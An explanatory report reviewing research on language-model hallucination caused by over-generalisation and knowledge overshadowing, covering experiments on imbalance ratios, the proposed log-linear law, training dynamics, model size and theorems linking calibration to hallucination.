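# Reducing hallucination in language models when its cause is over-generalisation

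## What does it mean to say that a model hallucinates by over-generalising?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Its writing is nearly always fluent but sometimes false. A fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported is usually called a *hallucination*. Some hallucinations repeat errors in the training text. Others appear nowhere in that text, and a model would still produce them if every sentence it learned from were true.

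In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) traced some hallucinations to *over-generalisation*, in which the model applies a pattern learned from frequent cases to a case where a rarer fact holds. A child who says "goed" makes the same sort of mistake by applying the usual "-ed" rule to an exception. If a frequent pattern is overriding a rarer fact, removing errors from the training text will not help, and a remedy has to reduce the pattern's influence on the model or increase the fact's.

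### How a model arrives at an answer

The pieces that a model predicts are *tokens*. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. Given the tokens so far (at first, the user's *prompt*), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is therefore a product:

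$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \text{prompt}, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

A language model generates each token based on the ones before it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes how an early wrong token can therefore lead to further errors. In training the model always continues from correct text, but in use it continues from what it has just written.

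The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, which number from millions to more than a trillion. Training sets these parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training sequence, which starts with *pre-training*. The parameters begin as random numbers. The model predicts each next token in a body of text that can contain trillions of tokens, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. This reduces the *loss*, the sum of $-\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ over the text. A token given probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that nothing in this procedure labels a statement as true or false.

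Pre-training yields a *base model*, which continues text and is not yet much use as an assistant. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions with good answers. Pre-training a large commercial model may take months, whereas fine-tuning for a new task typically takes minutes to hours. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a second model that has learned to approximate human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that returns +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Van Duijn and colleagues list how much knowledge a model gains after pre-training as an open question.

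### How true text can yield a false sentence

A language model has to give some probability to sentences that nobody wrote, or it could not answer new questions. Older models counted how often each word followed the one or two words before it in the training text. Any sequence that had never occurred got probability zero, as did every sentence containing it, which ruled out a lot of good English. The common fix was to add a fictitious count to every possible sequence. Modern networks handle unseen sentences better. They represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words that occur in similar contexts, so what a model learns about one word carries over to similar words. With either method, some of the unseen sentences that get probability are false, and the training text does not mark which ones.

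*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave this a mathematical form. It showed that the objective of pre-training leads to models that produce errors even when the training data contains none. The proof has to exclude some trivial models that never err, such as one that recites random sentences from its error-free training text, or one that answers every question with "I don't know". Those models fail at the aim of pre-training, which is to match the probabilities of the language as a whole.

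The same paper gives a small example of a model that errs because its input leaves out the word that matters. A trigram model, the dominant kind in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" and "his mind", but both end in "out of". The model must therefore make the same prediction for both, and if the two prompts are equally common it is wrong at least half the time. A modern model takes in the whole prompt, including "She" or "He". The claim behind over-generalisation is that such a model can still predict as though that word were missing.

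Many falsehoods do not fit this description. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows rules, but no rule predicts a birthday, so a model that has not stored the date can only guess. Most benchmarks reward guessing because they grade answers only as right or wrong. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. By contrast, when a model over-generalises, its wrong answer is the correct answer to a more common question, so we would expect the model to repeat it across attempts.

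*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists over-generalisation of dominant patterns as one of several causes of hallucination, along with gaps in the model's stored knowledge and failures to extract the right attribute. But *PretrainRL* (2026) calls the unequal frequency of facts a primary source of hallucination.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang and colleagues coined the term *knowledge overshadowing* for over-generalisation in which a frequent part of a prompt makes the model ignore a rarer part that should change the answer. In their opening example, a model asked for female researchers in deep learning may name Yoshua Bengio, a male pioneer of the field. They also asked OLMo, a model whose training text is public, for outstanding female AI scientists. OLMo correctly named Fei-Fei Li, then named a journalist called Emine Saner. It then named Yann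 LeCun and Bengio, as if the prompt had asked for AI scientists of either sex.

Because the training text is public, the group could also count mentions. For this request, the common combination had 431 mentions and the rare one had none. A count of zero fits the definition poorly, because it leaves nothing in the data to be overshadowed, but OLMo got the first name right, which suggests that the count missed something. A request for outstanding male nurses, which OLMo answered partly with names from soccer, fits better, since the common combination had 112,177 mentions and the rare one had 5,124.

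The 2024 paper states the definition with two letters whose roles switch between the formula and the examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, use a cleaner notation, which comes to the following. Take two groups of true statements that have most of their words in common, and call the shared words $X$. In the common group an extra word $a$ goes with $X$ and the answer is $A$. In the rare group the extra word is $b$ and the answer is $B$. The number of common examples for each rare one is the *imbalance ratio*, which the 2025 paper calls relative knowledge popularity. Overshadowing is then a collapse of one probability distribution into another:

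$$p(\text{answer} \mid X, b) \;\longrightarrow\; p(\text{answer} \mid X)$$

Since $A$ follows $X$ far more often than $B$ does, the right-hand side favours $A$, and the model answers the rare question with the answer to the common one. The 2025 paper gives an example similar to the original one, in which a model from the Qwen family was asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning and also answered Yoshua Bengio. The rare word changed from "female" to "African" but the answer stayed the same, as expected if the rare word has no influence.

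Both papers measure the collapse with the *relative hallucination rate*:

$$R = \frac{p(A \mid X, b)}{p(A \mid X, a)}$$

The numerator is how often the model wrongly gives the dominant answer to the rare question, and the denominator is how often it correctly gives that answer to the common one. Dividing corrects for a model that has not learned $A$ properly. If the model answers $A$ to 60 of 100 rare questions and 80 of 100 common ones, $R$ is 0.75. A value near 1 means that swapping $b$ for $a$ barely changes how often the model answers $A$. Because $R$ counts only the dominant answer, responding to the rare question with a different wrong answer or "I don't know" lowers $R$ just as a correct answer would.

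More recent and much larger models make mistakes that look similar. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the everyday example of asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which suits the distance, but the car has to be there to be washed. In their largest test, they described a scientist in terms that fitted two real people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and counted a wrong choice as a hallucination. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at low reasoning effort, chose wrongly in 699 of 2,925 questions. In 61% of those errors, it answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly, so it had the knowledge but still chose the wrong person.

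Hu and colleagues tested whether the models simply prefer famous names, and found that in every model setting the error rate was lower when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. They suggest that particular associations, such as those between a person and an award or an institution, draw the models towards the wrong candidate. They could not inspect the models' training data, so the link to frequency remains an inference. Still, the finding helps to clarify what "frequent" means in the definition. The imbalance ratio counts how often $A$ occurs with the shared words $X$, and a name can be famous without occurring especially often with $X$.

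### A toy model

The following model is an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The training data hold 100 examples of answer A for each one of answer B. The two questions share all their words except one, and that word settles which answer is correct. The model's prediction is a weighted average of two simpler predictions:

- one uses only the distinguishing word, and is always right;
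- the other uses only the shared words, and so gives A a probability of 100/101, about 0.99, whichever question comes in.

The shared words get weight $w$ and the distinguishing word gets $1-w$. On the rare question, where B is correct, this gives

$$p(A) = w \cdot \tfrac{100}{101}, \qquad p(B) = (1-w) + w \cdot \tfrac{1}{101}$$

| Weight on the shared words | p(A) | p(B) | More probable answer |
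|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.31 | A (wrong) |
| w = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B (correct) |

The switch happens at $w \approx 0.505$. At $w = 1$ the distinguishing word has no effect, the collapse is complete, and the model behaves like the trigram model with "She" and "He". At $w = 0$ the model fully distinguishes the two questions. On the common question it gives A a probability above 0.99 for either weight in the table, so if the software samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, the relative hallucination rates are about 0.70 and 0.40, almost exactly $w$. If the software always picks the more probable answer, the rate jumps from 0 to 1 as $w$ passes the switching point.

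Training can leave $w$ as high as 0.7 because the rare question adds little to the average loss. The loss on that question is 1.18, which is large, but the question appears only once in 101 examples, and the average loss over the data is about 0.019 per answer. Even a model that ignores the distinguishing word altogether has an average loss of only about 0.056. The minimum is still at $w = 0$, so the training objective discourages the error, but very weakly.

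Hu and colleagues write a model's prediction in a similar form, as a sum over possible readings of the prompt, each weighted by its probability. In their simplest case, the relative weights of the competing readings depend only on frequencies in pre-training, not on the prompt. They note that this assumption fails when a model has seen the competing cues together often enough to learn which one matters. The toy model allows for this by keeping $w$ separate from the 100-to-1 ratio, but doesn't explain what determines $w$.

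### Where a guardrail can act

Zhang and colleagues used the heading "Guardrails for Hallucination" for two measures applied while the model is producing an answer. The first removes words from the prompt in turn to find any whose absence hardly changes the prediction. The second then reduces the influence of the words that remain. This report uses *guardrail* more broadly, to mean any measure in data, training or use that is intended to reduce hallucination.

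The toy model shows what such measures can change. Changes to the training data alter the 100-to-1 ratio. A constraint in training, such as a penalty that keeps the model simple, may raise or lower $w$, and it is not obvious beforehand which. Fine-tuning can supply more examples of B, but it may damage other facts the model has stored. At run time, software can discount the part of the prediction that comes from the shared words without changing the model. Finally, the reward for answering affects whether a model that assigns probability 0.69 to A and 0.31 to B answers A or says it does not know.

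## How strong is the evidence that over-generalisation causes hallucination?

A guardrail that weakens frequent patterns will help only if those patterns cause the errors. Most of the evidence that they do comes from the two papers on knowledge overshadowing, and several other groups have since tested or extended the idea. There is good evidence that adding training examples of a common fact makes a model more likely to give that fact when asked about a rare one. The evidence is much weaker on why this happens, whether the problem is worse in larger models, and how many everyday hallucinations arise this way.

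### Counting mentions in OLMo's training text

When Zhang and colleagues tested OLMo in 2024, they counted mentions in its training text, Dolma, for only five prompts. Excluding the prompt with a count of zero, the imbalance was largest for male nurses (22 to 1) and smallest for a question about who was *not* known for the theory of relativity (1.6 to 1), to which OLMo answered Albert Einstein.

Five prompts are too few to link errors to frequency, especially as the group reported no prompts that OLMo answered correctly. Those prompts might have had equally high ratios. The answers also contain other kinds of error. When asked for famous homosexual marriages, OLMo first named Barack and Michelle Obama, which fits the over-generalisation account. It then paired David Burtka with a "Neil Patrick Gaskarth" instead of Neil Patrick Harris, and finished correctly with Ellen DeGeneres and Portia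 de Rossi. Two of the three couples were same-sex, so the word "homosexual" had some influence on the answer.

In a later study, *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) examined the same model and text more systematically. They looked for parts of a prompt that trigger a particular wrong answer wherever they appear. To do this, they built many new sentences around randomly chosen pieces of the original prompt and measured how often the same wrong answer returned. In one example, OLMo had to complete the name, beginning with "El", of a successful singer born in New York. It answered Elton John, when Elvis Crespo would have been correct. Adding a sentence about the singer never having watched *The Lion King*, a film Elton John wrote songs for, made the wrong answer even more likely. The associations that Sun and colleagues found in OLMo's output also appear in Dolma.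 This is better evidence than the five counts because they tested how changing the prompt affected the error, but they did not change the training data.

### Fine-tuning on invented facts

For that, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on data they controlled. They took invented statements, which no model could have learned in pre-training, and turned them into questions and answers. One question was when Rickard Macleod conducted groundbreaking research in psychology, and the answer was 2028. Other tasks concerned the location of an event, the gender of a person, and questions containing "not". For each rare example, the training set held 10, 25, 50 or 100 common ones. The models went through the data 40 times, and the group repeated each experiment five times. These are the relative hallucination rates, in per cent, for Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters:

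| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event time | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Event location | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Gender | 57.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| Negation | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

The rates rose with the ratio in the other models too, though from different starting points. The much smaller Pythia-410M rose from 16.5% to 26.3% on event times.

The researchers set the ratios themselves, so this is an experiment rather than a correlation in existing data. The design also separates the effect of imbalance from that of rarity. According to the appendix of the 2025 paper, each natural-language set holds a single rare example whether the ratio is 2:1 or 100:1. The model therefore sees the rare fact equally often at each ratio, and only the number of common examples changes.

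However, the measure counts only the dominant answer. Extra common examples could raise it by replacing a model's other wrong answers with the dominant one, even if the model never learned the rare fact. The experiments don't test whether the model had stored the rare fact and then failed to use it, which is what "overshadowing" suggests.

In one of the location sets, included in the 2025 appendix, five unrelated events, such as a composer moving to Paris and a survey of an island, all have the answer Dubai, and a sixth has the answer Istanbul. The six prompts share little except the wording of the question. The model learns that the answer to this sort of question is Dubai, and has to memorise one exception. This is a plain case of over-generalisation, much like "goed". It is quite different from the example of the female researchers, where the model presumably has plenty of text about Yoshua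 Bengio being a man and names him anyway.

### Random tokens and the log-linear law

In ordinary language the same fact can appear in many wordings, which makes an exact ratio hard to set. The group therefore also used sequences of randomly chosen tokens, in which some shared tokens and a distinguishing token lead to an answer token. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues varied three quantities one at a time. These were the imbalance ratio $P$, the number of parameters $S$, and the *relative length* $L$, which is the length of the prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part:

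$$L = \frac{\text{len}(X) + \text{len}(b)}{\text{len}(b)}$$

A model completed the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". The prompt has seven tokens, and the distinguishing part is the single token "singer", so $L$ is 7.

The group found that the relative hallucination rate $R$ rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of each quantity, and called this the *log-linear law*:

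$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the three values with a subscript $c$ are constants the group fitted to the data. Under the law, each doubling of the imbalance ratio adds the same number of percentage points to the rate, and $P_c$ is the ratio at which the rate would be zero.

The law can hold only over a limited range, because at high enough ratios it gives rates above 100%. Even within the tested range, the 2024 figures do not lie on a very straight line. For Llama-2-7B on event times, raising the ratio from 25:1 to 50:1 adds 8.4 points and raising it from 50:1 to 100:1 adds 11.7, so the curve gets steeper. For the smallest Pythia model on random tokens, the same two doublings add 18.4 and 3.2 points, so the curve flattens as it nears 100%. The rate rises with the ratio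 in both cases, but the curves differ in shape, so calling the relationship a law seems too strong.

The group then used the lines from the random-token data to predict hallucination rates for models fine-tuned on natural-language tasks, and reported an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%. If this result holds up, a developer could estimate the rate before training. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 figures. At 10:1, Llama-2-7B had a rate of 78.5% on random tokens and 45.7% on event times, so using the first rate to predict the second would give a relative error of 72%. The 2025 models may have behaved differently, or the group may have adjusted the lines to each task. Either way, I would want an independent test before relying on the 8.0% figure.

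The amount of training data is also unclear. The main text of the 2025 paper gives 19.6 million tokens and a table gives 1.96 million. The smaller figure looks more likely. The appendix describes 100 sets at each of six ratios, which comes to 19,800 examples (though its table has 11,800). If the answers and distinguishing parts were one token each, repeating all 19,800 examples at six lengths would take about 3.9 million tokens, which is closer to the smaller figure. The models also may not have started from random parameters. According to the main text they did, but the appendix refers to fine-tuning on the synthetic data and lists the same settings as in 2024, when the group acknowledged that it lacked the computing resources to pre-train its own large model.

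### The generalisation bound

Zhang and colleagues explain these results by over-generalisation. In support, they derived a *generalisation bound*, which is an upper limit on a model's expected error on new examples of the kind it trained on. For the common facts, with $m$ training examples, the bound is

$$\mathcal{R}(f) \;\lesssim\; \widehat{\mathcal{R}}(f) + 2\mu\,\widehat{\mathfrak{R}}(\mathcal{F}) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

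- $\mathcal{R}(f)$ is the expected loss of the model $f$ on new examples of the common facts, and $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}(f)$ is its average loss on the training examples.
- $\widehat{\mathfrak{R}}(\mathcal{F})$ measures how flexible the whole class of models is, by how well its members could fit random noise.
- $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss reacts to a change in the model's output.
- $\delta$ is the probability that the limit fails.

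The last term shrinks as common examples accumulate. With $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.39 for 10 examples and 0.12 for 100. The relative length enters through $\mu$:

$$\mu = \sqrt{1 + \Big(\sum_{y' \neq y} \tfrac{1}{h(L)}\Big)^2}\;\big[1 - \text{softmax}(s)\big]$$

The sum runs over all wrong answers $y'$, and $s$ is the lowest score that the model gives the right answer on any common example (softmax turns scores into probabilities). The group assumes that, late in training, the model gives almost no probability to wrong answers to the common questions, and so treats $h$ as a function that grows with $L$. A longer shared text then makes $\mu$ smaller.

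More common examples and longer shared text both tighten the bound and raise the hallucination rate. The group concludes that over-generalisation produces the hallucinations, but this doesn't follow, because the bound covers only the common facts. A model can have a tiny error on the common questions and still answer the rare one correctly, as the toy model does at $w = 0$. A tighter bound doesn't guarantee a lower error even on the common facts.

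The bound is also hard to reconcile with the third part of the law. The flexibility term normally grows with the number of parameters, so the bound should be looser for larger models. If a tighter bound went with more hallucination, larger models would hallucinate less, but the group reports the opposite. The derivation avoids this problem by treating everything except $m$ and $L$ as constant.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues also measured generalisation more directly, by how consistently different training examples push the parameters in the same direction. This measure, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, rose along with the hallucination rate. But if 100 of 101 examples have the same answer, they will tend to push the parameters the same way regardless of what happens to the other one. Imbalance in the data could therefore raise both the ratio and the hallucination rate without either causing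 the other. A better test would hold the data fixed and change only how the model generalises. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this by increasing weight decay, a form of regularisation, which raised both the ratio and the hallucination rate.

### What happens with longer training

The most informative follow-up is *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* by Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025). They trained Pythia models from scratch on random tokens and measured the relative hallucination rate after every pass through the data. In many of their settings, the rate climbed to nearly 100% early in training and then fell back to 0%.

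Their explanation is that common examples make up most of the loss at first, so training mainly improves the answers to those. Once the model has learned them, the rare examples account for much of the remaining loss, so further training improves the answers to those instead. This fits the toy model, where the incentive to use the distinguishing word is so weak that other improvements would come first.

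If that is right, overshadowing is a stage of training, and the log-linear law describes models whose training stopped partway through. Huang and colleagues even found that the errors started and ended sooner when the imbalance ratio was higher. However, they kept the total number of tokens fixed, so a training set at 100:1 held far fewer rare facts than one at 5:1 (roughly 4,300 against 72,000 in the sets of 2.6 million tokens). With fewer rare facts to memorise, a model can finish sooner, whatever effect the ratio itself has.

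Recovery took longer with more data, which is one reason the uncertainty about whether the figure is 19.6 or 1.96 million tokens matters. It also took longer with invented facts in ordinary language than with random tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, and Huang and colleagues suggest that these models never get enough training on the rare facts for the errors to disappear. This is plausible, but they are extrapolating from models with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

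They also looked inside the models, which comes closer than the bound does to testing the proposed cause. Components called *attention heads* determine how much each position draws on the tokens before it. Heads that concentrated on the distinguishing token appeared when the hallucination rate fell, and some of them disappeared when it rose. We would expect this if the errors arise because the model gives that token too little weight. But this is still a correlation, and the heads might develop as a result of learning the rare facts.

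In a few examples, the group removed most of the other connections from a 410-million-parameter model and reported that it then gave the right answer. For each example, they chose the number of connections to remove that most favoured the right answer, which partly explains the success. Still, the examples suggest that the model had stored something about the rare fact even while it was answering with the common one.

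### Do larger models make more of these errors?

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that the hallucination rate rises with the size of the model, and in 2025 they made size part of the law. Their reasoning is that larger models compress their training data more efficiently, and so merge rare facts into common patterns. These are the 2024 rates on random tokens, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | 10:1 | 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
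|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6 | 98.3 | 88.8 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3 | 100.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 78.5 | 100.0 | 90.3 |

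The Pythia models share one design, so they give the fairest comparison of model sizes. The largest is 17 times the size of the smallest and has an average rate 4.8 points higher, though its rate at 100:1 is lower. Switching families makes a bigger difference. Phi-2 has as many parameters as the largest Pythia model, but its average rate is 6.6 points higher.

Model families differ in their design and pre-training data, and here their fine-tuning also differed. The group updated the Pythia and Phi-2 models after every 16 examples but the three largest models after every example, so the largest models went through 16 times as many updates on the same data. The results on invented facts also don't consistently follow model size. On event times, GPT-J had a lower rate than Phi-2, a model less than half its size, at three of the four ratios.

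Experiments by Huang and colleagues may explain this. Larger models started making the errors sooner and also recovered faster, so whether a larger model looks worse depends on when training stops.

A related experiment found no benefit from model size. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and made surnames predict some of the attributes, with a correlation they could set anywhere from zero to one. This misleading pattern ran across thousands of people, whereas Zhang and colleagues used one dominant answer per set. As the correlation grew stronger, models recalled facts about people in the training data less accurately. Although they had been fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the training data, they also did this less often. Models with 100 million to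 1 billion parameters all behaved this way.

I read these results as good evidence that moderate increases in size do not remove the problem, and poor evidence that size makes it worse.

### Evidence from widely used models

Zhang and colleagues offer a handful of examples from the larger models of 2024 and 2025. They asked GPT-4o how likely a cat was to be alive if it was already dead when someone put it into Schrödinger's box, and GPT-4o answered 0%. When a longer prompt listed a dead cat among the other contents of the box, it answered 50%, as in the famous version of the puzzle. The longer prompt increases the relative length, but it also adds the details that make the puzzle recognisable, so length may not explain the change. In another example, DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on that subject.

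The group had no access to these models' training data and could not vary the imbalance ratio, so the examples are only illustrations. One example from the 2024 paper even conflicts with the strict definition of overshadowing. Asked for female AI scientists, a GPT-3.5 model named Yoshua Bengio and added that he is not female. The word "female" clearly affected the output, but not enough to change the name.

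Wang and colleagues used questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models each question ten times and took each model's most common answer. To estimate how closely the question and the answer are associated, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention the names in both and divided by the number that mention the names in either. The higher this ratio, the more consistently the models repeated their answer and the more confident they rated themselves.

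This fits the expectation that errors caused by over-generalisation recur across attempts. But the group computed the overlap for both right and wrong answers, and a right answer will often share articles with its question. To show that association causes the errors, they would need to compare each wrong answer's overlap with that of the right answer to the same question.

### How many hallucinations could over-generalisation explain?

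None of these studies estimates the share. Sun and colleagues do provide a way to separate over-generalisation from other causes. They define the association between a piece of the prompt $s$ and a piece of the output $o$ as

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{p(o \text{ in output} \mid s \text{ in prompt})}{p(o \text{ in output})}$$

If a name appears in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of those where the prompt contains a certain phrase, the association between the name and the phrase is $\log 20$, or about 3. Under some simplifying assumptions, a model hallucinates when the prompt is more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. When the wrong answer's association is far stronger, the model is confidently wrong, and Sun and colleagues put overshadowing in this group. When the two associations are about equal, and especially when both are near zero, the outcome is close to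 chance. They put very rare facts and unfamiliar inputs in this second group, and DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday seem to belong there too.

The share of facts that a model lacks altogether limits how much hallucination over-generalisation can explain. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it. Two of these questions reversed the fact. For example, if the text said where a band first played, a reversed question asked which band first played at that club.

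GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without reasoning first. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled.

This shows that large models often fail on rare facts they have stored, which makes over-generalisation a more plausible explanation for their errors. It does not show that a more common fact caused the failures. A model may also fail because the question reverses the direction in which it learned the fact, or because the wording is unfamiliar. So for these models and these facts, missing knowledge can explain only a small part of the failures, while over-generalisation could explain anything from very little to most of the rest. The proportion of missing facts is probably higher for subjects that Wikipedia covers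 poorly. Hu and colleagues also found many errors in large models that had the relevant knowledge, but they make no claim about how common such errors are outside their test.

Researchers could use an open model such as OLMo to estimate directly how often over-generalisation causes hallucination. They could take a large random sample of the model's wrong answers, check how many are the right answer to a more common question with nearly the same words, and count how often each of the two facts appears in the training text.

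## Must a model that generalises also hallucinate?

A model can state falsehoods even when no common fact overrides a rarer one. Several theorems establish a minimum amount of hallucination from other causes, such as facts missing from the training data or too little memory. But under each theorem, a model can avoid falsehoods by giving up something else, so none of them proves that a model has to hallucinate.

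### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on hallucination about arbitrary facts, which are facts that nobody could work out from others. Their example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that has not seen the post cannot distinguish it from the many similar sentences about other people and lunches, nearly all of which are false.

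The limit depends on the *monofact rate*, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of training statements. Suppose the data consist of ten statements, with one fact stated five times, another three times, and two facts once each. The monofact rate is 2/10. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 2 in 10 chance that its fact appeared nowhere else in the data. We can therefore expect about 20% of new statements from the same source to contain facts missing from the data. This method goes back to Alan Turing and is accurate for large samples.

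The limit also depends on *miscalibration*. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a new statement from the source expresses the claim $y$, and $g(y)$ the probability that the model generates it. Sort the claims into bins, so that each bin $B$ holds claims with similar values of $g$. Then

$$\text{Mis} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{B}\sum_{y \in B}\left|\frac{p(B)}{|B|} - g(y)\right|$$

where $p(B)$ is the total probability of the claims in the bin and $|B|$ is their number. A calibrated model has a miscalibration of zero. It need not give each claim the right probability, as long as the probabilities are right on average among the claims it treats alike. In the same way, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%.

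The theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{monofact rate} - \text{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training statements, and $e^{-s}$ is the largest possible ratio of true claims to false ones. For example, suppose that 200,000 of a million training statements about lunches each contain a fact that appears nowhere else. If the miscalibration is 0.05, there are a million false claims for each true one, and $\delta$ is 0.01, then the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.006, so at least 14% of the statements the model generates are false.

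About 20% of new statements will contain facts missing from the training data, so a well-calibrated model assigns about 20% of its probability to claims absent from that data. It cannot distinguish the true claims from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala assume that the model receives no prompt and that the training statements are independent draws from a fixed source, contain no errors and express at most one fact each. Their most important assumption is that, after training, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true. They also prove versions of their bound that relax this assumption somewhat, but the bound weakens as some unseen claims become much more likely than others. For example, if many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and guess well.

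This argument does not involve a dominant fact. The bound is highest when every fact appears exactly once, so that no fact is more common than any other. The bound also comes from facts the model has never seen, whereas overshadowing affects facts it has seen. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that nearly attains the bound by reciting random facts from the training data most of the time and otherwise generating random unseen claims. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at about the monofact rate, yet it never makes a mistake when it recites a fact that appeared only once.

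So the two explanations can both be right, and over-generalisation could explain some errors that the theorem does not. The theorem does not explain errors on systematic facts, such as whether 17 is less than 252,395, or on arbitrary facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that most references to books and articles appear many times, yet models were notorious for inventing them. They suggest that the models lacked the capacity to store all the references. Over-generalisation is another possible cause. DeepSeek-V3's mistake about Kaplan, for example, looked more like a common association than a random guess.

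### Questions, and the option of not answering

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their proof uses the model as a classifier. It counts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of possible false answers. The test set is half valid answers and half random false ones. If the classifier wrongly accepts 30% of the false answers, each of those has a probability above $1/E$, so the model must generate false answers more than 30% of the time. Valid answers that it wrongly rejects also count, as long as the model is calibrated. Together these give

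$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{V}{E} - \text{calibration gap}$$

where $V$ is the number of valid answers to a question. The calibration gap compares how often answers above the threshold occur in the training distribution with how often the model generates them.

For arbitrary facts, the lower bound on errors again depends on the monofact rate, now counted over questions that appear exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". For example, Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure is approximate. With perfect calibration, their formula guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9% for a billion training examples but only 7.7% for a million, because one of the correction terms shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows.

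Pre-training tends to close the calibration gap. Suppose the answers above the threshold make up 80% of the source text but only 70% of the model's output. The loss would fall if all their probabilities were raised by the same small factor and the rest were lowered to keep the total at 1. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment will therefore have almost no gap once training reaches a minimum.

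OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. The test measures calibration differently from the theorem, but the result suggests that later training can make calibration worse. A model that only recites its training text escapes the bound by being badly calibrated. In the lunch example, 20% of new statements contain facts the model has not seen. It gives these statements zero probability, so its miscalibration is at least 0.2 and the bound falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a program with a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is also badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

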